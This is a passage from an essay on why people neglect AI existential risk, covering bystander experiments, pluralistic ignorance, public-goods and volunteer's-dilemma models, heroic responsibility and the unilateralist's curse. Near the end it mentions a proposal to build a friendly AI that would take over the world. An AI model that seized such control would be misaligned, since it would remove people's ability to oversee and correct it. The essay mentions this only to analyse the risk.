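People have also become concerned about other risks without an alarm. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them. But the report came about because a smaller group was already worried. Concern about recombinant DNA began with a few scientists and led to the Asilomar conference, though other scientists objected throughout. Grace thinks groups usually respond to danger through conversation, which embarrassment slows but doesn't stop. For example, somebody mentions a smell, perhaps as a joke, somebody else takes it a little more seriously, and a third person goes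 to look.

Her examples show that concern can grow without an alarm. But people did come to worry about all of these risks, so the examples don't show how often concern grows soon enough, and she admits that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". In the original smoke-filled room experiment, most groups didn't report the smoke, though they had only minutes to do so.

Grace also doubts that fear of looking afraid is the whole problem. In the seizure experiment, nobody could see how subjects reacted, but the presence of others still inhibited them. She finds it as hard to wear a cape in public, or to leave a questionnaire because hundred-dollar bills are falling outside the window, as to show fear. When groups and individuals react differently, the individuals may be wrong, since company can calm people who would otherwise panic.

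If social pressure only slows people down, modest remedies can help. Grace suggests that worried people say so early, which makes it easier for the next person, and discuss a risk in pairs or small groups before facing a large audience. A hundred rooms of five people will respond to an alarm better than one auditorium of 500, because some of the small groups will leave and the others may see them go. Published figures help too, since a worried person can point to them instead of relying on their own judgement. She would also like people to write cautious policies well in advance, when caution isn't embarrassing. An AI company could have the equivalent of a fire warden, with authority to halt a project.

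She also proposes building the alarm that Yudkowsky says will never come, since fire alarms are made by people. Researchers could choose measurable benchmarks in advance and get respected authorities to agree on which precautions to take when an AI system reaches them. This answers part of his argument, because people can agree on a trigger without agreeing on what it proves. But they would still have to agree on the trigger while disagreeing about the danger.

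### How closely AI risk resembles the smoke-filled room

The analogy fits best in the ambiguity of the danger. Smoke might be steam, and an impressive result in AI might be a step towards general intelligence or a trick that works on one task. Yudkowsky thinks that when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people mostly learned that chess was easier for machines than they had supposed. Fischer and colleagues found that clear danger weakens the bystander effect, which suggests that the effect should be strong for a danger this unclear.

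Bystanders to an existential risk are also among its potential victims, as in the smoke-filled room experiment but not the seizure experiment. Yudkowsky uses this to rule out selfishness as the explanation for their inaction. But leaving a smoky room makes a person safer, while giving up a career to work on AI safety barely changes that person's own chance of survival. A selfish person would therefore flee the smoke but could still free ride on other people's efforts to reduce AI risk.

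The calm is much less complete than in the experiment. A subject in the smoke-filled room saw two people who seemed unconcerned. Anyone who follows AI has seen well-known scientists say that they are frightened, and Grace thinks that one ally is often enough to free a person from the pressure to conform. But people may be influenced more by how their own colleagues react, and the situation of a worried researcher in a relaxed laboratory is closer to the original experiment.

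AI researchers are also not strangers and have had years to talk, both of which should weaken the effect, but talking doesn't always help. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel at which most of the eminent speakers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two others kept quiet. When he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years, there was a silence, then two tentative answers. He takes this to mean that their earlier confidence had been partly for show, though they may have just found an unusual question hard.

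Expert disagreement is the most serious difference. Nobody in the smoke-filled room knew more than anyone else, so nobody's calm was worth copying. But some people who are calm about AI have studied the arguments and rejected them, and it is reasonable to give their opinion some weight. The opinion of an expert who has never encountered the arguments deserves much less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is useful here because it compares experts' agreement with statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" to their familiarity with ideas from AI safety. Experts are also not uniformly calm. In a survey that Grace helped run, the median machine learning expert gave a 5% chance that highly capable AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

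### Whether anybody is reacting

If pluralistic ignorance explains the neglect of AI risk, people should be more worried about an AI catastrophe than they think others are. No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people both how worried they are and how worried they think others are. Researchers have made this kind of comparison for climate change, and found that people underestimate how many others support action. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) builds on that work by testing whether AI models can predict what people think others believe. The closest research on AI is about people's willingness to use it, and finds that they underestimate how favourably others view the technology. If people made the same mistake about catastrophe, they would overestimate how worried others are, and pluralistic ignorance would be the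 wrong explanation.

In surveys, many people say they are concerned about AI. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, while 8% think it has done too much. Even among people who expect AI's impact to be very positive, 43% want more regulation. Clearer Thinking studied 16 worries about AI and found that demographic factors explained only 8% of the variation in how concerned people were. People who tell pollsters about their concern may still hide it from each other.

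Most of this is not concern about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. The suggested reasons include that people avoid thinking about death and are bad at imagining exponential growth. Like most of the errors on Yudkowsky's 2008 list, these would affect a person even when alone.

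Some audiences are already very worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports anonymous estimates of existential risk from AI by 89 people at a Harvard event. The average was 50.5% beforehand and 56.9% afterwards. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and the rise could have come from the speakers' arguments or from being among people who took the subject seriously. Only the second would be evidence for Yudkowsky's explanation.

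So some people are now reacting to AI. Governments have started to regulate it, and 49% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, though energy costs and local disruption are among the reasons. This happened without any single event that everybody accepted as an alarm, much as Grace would expect. There is also some support for Yudkowsky's prediction that people would go on disputing the danger as AI improved. They still dispute it, even though chatbots can now hold the kind of sensible conversation that he imagined sceptics demanding. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg center, says that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". People who are openly worried and waiting for someone else to act are closer to the students in the seizure experiment, who knew that something was wrong and thought that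 others could deal with it. Because they are open about their worry, they are not suffering from pluralistic ignorance.

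## 2002 to 2026: public goods theory and heroic responsibility

People who worry openly about a danger and still wait for others to act may not be making a mistake. When everyone benefits from something whether or not they contribute, each person can do better by leaving the contribution to others, which economists call free riding. If free riding explains why people neglect existential risks, they would continue to do so even if everyone showed their alarm and judged the danger correctly.

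### Survival as a public good

Someone who supplies a public good can't stop others from enjoying it, and one person's enjoyment doesn't use it up. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Existential Risks* that a lower risk of extinction is a public good for the whole world, and that markets may therefore supply too little of it.

Suppose a measure costs 100 and is worth 1,000 to the world. A country that receives 5% of the benefit gains 50. It would lose 50 by paying for the measure alone, so it declines. Twenty such countries could each pay 5 and receive 50, but each would do better if the other nineteen covered the cost.

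Bostrom (2013) added in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that most of the people who would benefit are not yet born. Suppose the same measure is worth a further 100,000 to them. A world government would end the free riding between countries, but if it counted only the benefits to the living, it would still pay at most 1,000 for something worth 101,000. Bostrom writes that future people would gladly pay people alive today for a little more effort, but have no way to make the trade. This part of the argument depends on an ethical view, because some philosophers hold that people who never come to exist have lost nothing.

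In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, developed the argument in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He adds that a company can sell a more capable AI system, while much of the benefit of its safety research goes to rivals and later generations. Companies therefore build dangerous capabilities faster than defences. A government that prevents a catastrophe cannot point to a visible result. Voters gain almost nothing by studying a global risk, since one person has so little influence over it. This last point makes the two accounts harder to separate, because a person who seems not to have noticed an emergency may have had no reason to look.

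The lecture also contains a good reply to the simple version of the free-riding story. Leigh cites the economist Charles Jones, who asked how much a society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI if it gave no weight to future generations. Jones's baseline answer is above 8% of GDP a year. His method starts from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. If each person in a country of 50 million would pay $50 to cut that risk by one in 100,000, a measure that cut the risk of extinction by the same amount would be worth $2.5 billion to them. If the measure cost less, the country would gain by paying the full cost, even if every other country did nothing.

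So free riding explains the inaction of one citizen, who stands to gain $50, much better than the inaction of a large state. But the calculation assumes the state believes that the risk is real and that the measure would work. A government that doubts either can decline to act without free riding or being biased.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Free riding can also produce the bystander effect. In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group, and connected it to Darley and Latané's diffusion of responsibility.

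Each of *N* people decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to volunteer at a cost *c*. If at least one volunteers, everybody receives a benefit *b* larger than *c*. If nobody does, nobody receives anything. A person alone will always volunteer, since *b* − *c* is better than nothing. In a group, each person would rather somebody else volunteered.

If everyone reasons in the same way, the only stable outcome is for each person to leave the decision partly to chance. Call the probability that a person abstains *q*. Volunteering yields *b* − *c* for certain. Abstaining yields *b* unless all the others abstain too, so it is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)) on average. People will mix the two choices only if they are equally good:

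*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1))

which gives

*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1))

The chance that all *N* people abstain is *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). If helping costs a quarter of what it is worth to each person, the results are:

| People in the group | Chance that a given person volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 20 | 7% | 23% |
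| 100 | 1% | 25% |

The second column shows a bystander effect among people who all know there is an emergency, want somebody to deal with it and reason without error. The pattern is a little like the fall in the individual rate in the seizure experiment. But the third column is wrong about real groups. The model predicts that somebody is less likely to help as the group grows, while in the street-camera footage somebody was more likely to help when more people were present.

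Laboratory versions of the game show the same mismatch. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) describes an experiment closer to an emergency, in which one subject steadily lost money until a bystander paid a fixed cost to stop the loss. Most bystanders who were alone paid at once. With two bystanders, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer and were less likely to pay at all. Yet victims with more bystanders got help sooner and more often.

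Campos-Mercade explains this by dropping the assumption that everyone is alike. About 30% of the subjects did not help under any conditions. A victim with one bystander therefore had a 30% chance of facing someone who would never help, while the chance that all four bystanders would never help was 0.3^4, or less than 1%. The subjects who were willing to help still waited for each other, but almost every large group contained somebody who would eventually help.

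Pluralistic ignorance can't explain why the bystanders waited, because they knew exactly how much the victim was losing. Campos-Mercade argues that a weaker sense of responsibility can't explain it either, since it should make people less likely to help, not slower. The argument is persuasive for people who helped late, since they were clearly willing to pay, but less so for people in the larger groups who never helped, who may have both felt less responsible and hoped that somebody else would pay.

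The model fits existential risk only loosely, because one volunteer is rarely enough and there are billions of possible volunteers. Campos-Mercade cites experiments with up to 300 people in which group size stopped making a difference once groups were very large. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) changes the model so that the burden on each volunteer falls as more people volunteer. If that burden is also small enough to start with, a larger group can be more likely to act. Something like this may happen in a new research field, where the first few people take the largest risk with their careers.

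### Telling the accounts apart

Free riding explains why people leave a shared danger to others, but not why they stay in a smoky room that they could leave. A person or country has few ways to protect only itself from extinction, but has more against smaller catastrophes. Leigh points out that SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika all gave warning of a pandemic, and that many rich countries still entered 2020 without enough protective equipment or testing. A national stockpile of masks mainly protects the country that bought it, so free riding between countries is a poor explanation for not having one. Governments paid for a response once the danger was plain. Jones puts the cost of limiting deaths from COVID at around 4% of GDP.

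This suggests a failure to perceive or attend to danger, though not necessarily a bystander effect. Politicians who get no credit for prevention would behave the same way if theirs were the only country in the world.

Discussion should also affect pluralistic ignorance and free riding differently. Under pluralistic ignorance, people who tell each other honestly what they think should become more worried and then act. Free riders already know about the danger, so hearing that others are afraid gives them no new reason to contribute. They can still use discussion to agree on who will volunteer or to promise that each will contribute, but large groups then need some way to enforce the promise.

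The behaviour of those with a large private stake is a further clue to why a risk is neglected. If free riding is the problem, big countries should do much more than small ones, because they keep more of the benefit. If they do nothing even when paying the whole cost themselves would leave them better off, they have probably misjudged the danger or concluded that it is small. AI companies are a bad test because their leaders would die in an extinction like everybody else, but also profit from building the technology. A company that carries on could be reckless, mistaken about the risk or correct about it.

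### Heroic responsibility

In his fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky proposes a norm that directly opposes diffusion of responsibility. In chapter 75, Hermione has been trying to stop bullying at school. Harry tells her that reporting it to Professor McGonagall doesn't finish the job, and that if McGonagall fails, the failure is still Hermione's. He calls this heroic responsibility, and says that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". *Heroic Responsibility*, a page on LessWrong, a forum popular with Yudkowsky's readers, defines it as the responsibility to get something done no matter what, without shifting any of that responsibility on to others.

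A witness who followed the norm would behave as if there were no other witnesses. If each of five listeners in the seizure experiment had been as likely to report the fit as those who thought they were alone, the chance that nobody reported it before it ended would have been less than one in 10,000. The norm is false as a statement about blame, since five people can't each be wholly at fault for the same failure, but it makes more sense as a rule for deciding what to do. It also addresses only one of the bystander problems, because someone who mistakes smoke for steam doesn't see an emergency to take responsibility for.

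Defenders of heroic responsibility like to cite E. D. Morel, who worked for a shipping company in the 1890s. He noticed that its ships carried guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber, and worked out that somebody was taking the rubber by force. Exposing this was not his job, but he set out to do it.

Some people seem to act like this without any norm. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave $10 to everyone in a small group except one member. Any of the others could volunteer to give up $1, or $4 in some sessions, and the member without money then received the same amount the volunteer had left, $9 or $6. Only the first volunteer paid. Subjects had 30 seconds to decide, and one option was to volunteer at the first possible instant, which makes sense only for someone who wants to be the one who helps. Between 15% and 36% chose it, with the lowest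 share when helping cost $4 and was anonymous. Even at 15%, a group of 20 would have a 96% chance of containing at least one such person. However, the share fell as the price rose, and $4 is a much smaller sacrifice than a career.

Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that these people can overcome free riding "unless widespread participation is needed". Existential risks differ greatly in how many actors must take part to prevent them. Bostrom notes that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole planet, so one determined state would be enough. Protecting the climate may require most industrial countries. Stopping an arms race or abandoning a dangerous line of research may require every state, because a single defector could undo the others' work. In those cases, someone who takes full responsibility may spend years persuading others, but still needs their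 agreement.

### The case against heroes

The norm can harm the people who adopt it. In an online debate in 2025, one participant described a friend who threatened suicide and blamed them for not helping enough. They called heroic responsibility "immensely toxic" to them in that friendship, and said they could get out only by deciding that the friend's life was not theirs to fix. Others replied that nobody can impose heroic responsibility on another person, since people choose the problems they take on. This reading is humane, but Harry allows no excuses in his speech. It also makes the norm less effective against diffusion of responsibility, because if each person may decide whether extinction is their problem, everyone can still leave it to somebody else.

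Heroes can also get in each other's way. One critic worried that 100 people who could solve a problem by each doing 1% of it will instead each attempt all of it and manage 0.01%, leaving 99% undone. They may also neglect management and maintenance, or leave a useful job because it can't solve everything. A contributor to the same forum had argued years earlier that heroes need sidekicks, and that constant talk of heroism drives such people away. Yudkowsky endorsed the argument and apologised. Defenders of heroic responsibility answer that a good assistant takes it too, for a smaller task, and that the world has lost far more through people doing too little than through people attempting too much. They may be right about the second point, but they admit that harm from omissions is hard to count.

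Heroic responsibility does not require the goal to be good. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, a November 2025 post by the pseudonymous writer Dumbledore's Army, observes that Martin Luther King and Osama bin Laden both took responsibility for causes that nobody had assigned to them. One commenter replied that trying hard to do what you believe is right still shows moral strength. Another argument in the wider debate was that bad people will ignore any warning against heroism, so good people gain nothing by heeding it. But the warning is mainly for well-meaning people who are wrong, and they might listen.

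The sharpest dispute was about the leaders of AI companies. Critics said that several companies were racing to build superintelligence and forcing it on everybody, while each told itself that it was saving the world. They thought heroic responsibility, or something like it, had contributed to this. Heroic responsibility would also seem to justify Sam Altman in resisting the OpenAI board that tried to fire him, if he believed that the board was obstructing his mission. Bostrom had warned of a related danger in 2013, that people could use speculative risks to excuse aggression or the loss of civil liberties.

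Yudkowsky's defenders argued that heroic responsibility keeps ordinary moral limits. He has written at length that high stakes don't license lying to yourself or breaking moral rules, and they regard joining a race that you expect to end badly as the opposite of what he meant. They added that a founder would fight to keep his job with or without a theory of heroism, and that people at the top of these companies may want power more than responsibility. The critics answered that outsiders can't easily tell a desire for power from a sense of responsibility, and that Yudkowsky once proposed building a friendly AI to take over the world and make it safe.

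Nobody in the debate showed that the idea had changed what any company did, so the charge that it helped cause the race is speculative. The defence is accurate about Yudkowsky's writings, but people are more likely to repeat a phrase like "no matter what" than the limits that go with it. Someone who respects those limits can also still make an honest mistake.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten laboratories could each release a technology that would in fact do great harm. All ten mean well and think carefully, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the release would be good. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one releases the technology, which is enough to cause the harm. With 50 laboratories, that chance rises to 92%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

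As with the group rate in the seizure experiment, each additional person who might act raises the chance that someone will. This made the victim safer in the experiment because the act was helpful, but it makes everyone less safe when the act is harmful. A norm of acting without waiting for anyone's permission increases that danger.

One remedy is for the laboratories to compare their conclusions and act only if most of them agree. If their errors are independent, the chance that six or more of the ten make the same mistake is about three in a million. In practice they read the same papers and hire from the same places, so their errors would be correlated and the protection would be weaker.

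The groups in the smoke-filled room also waited, in effect, for a majority, and most of them never reported the smoke. But a false alarm about smoke does little harm, while nobody can undo the release of a dangerous technology. People can therefore raise an alarm on their own judgement and still refuse to take a drastic step alone. The decision is harder when the drastic step is itself supposed to prevent a disaster, such as building a powerful AI system before somebody less careful does.
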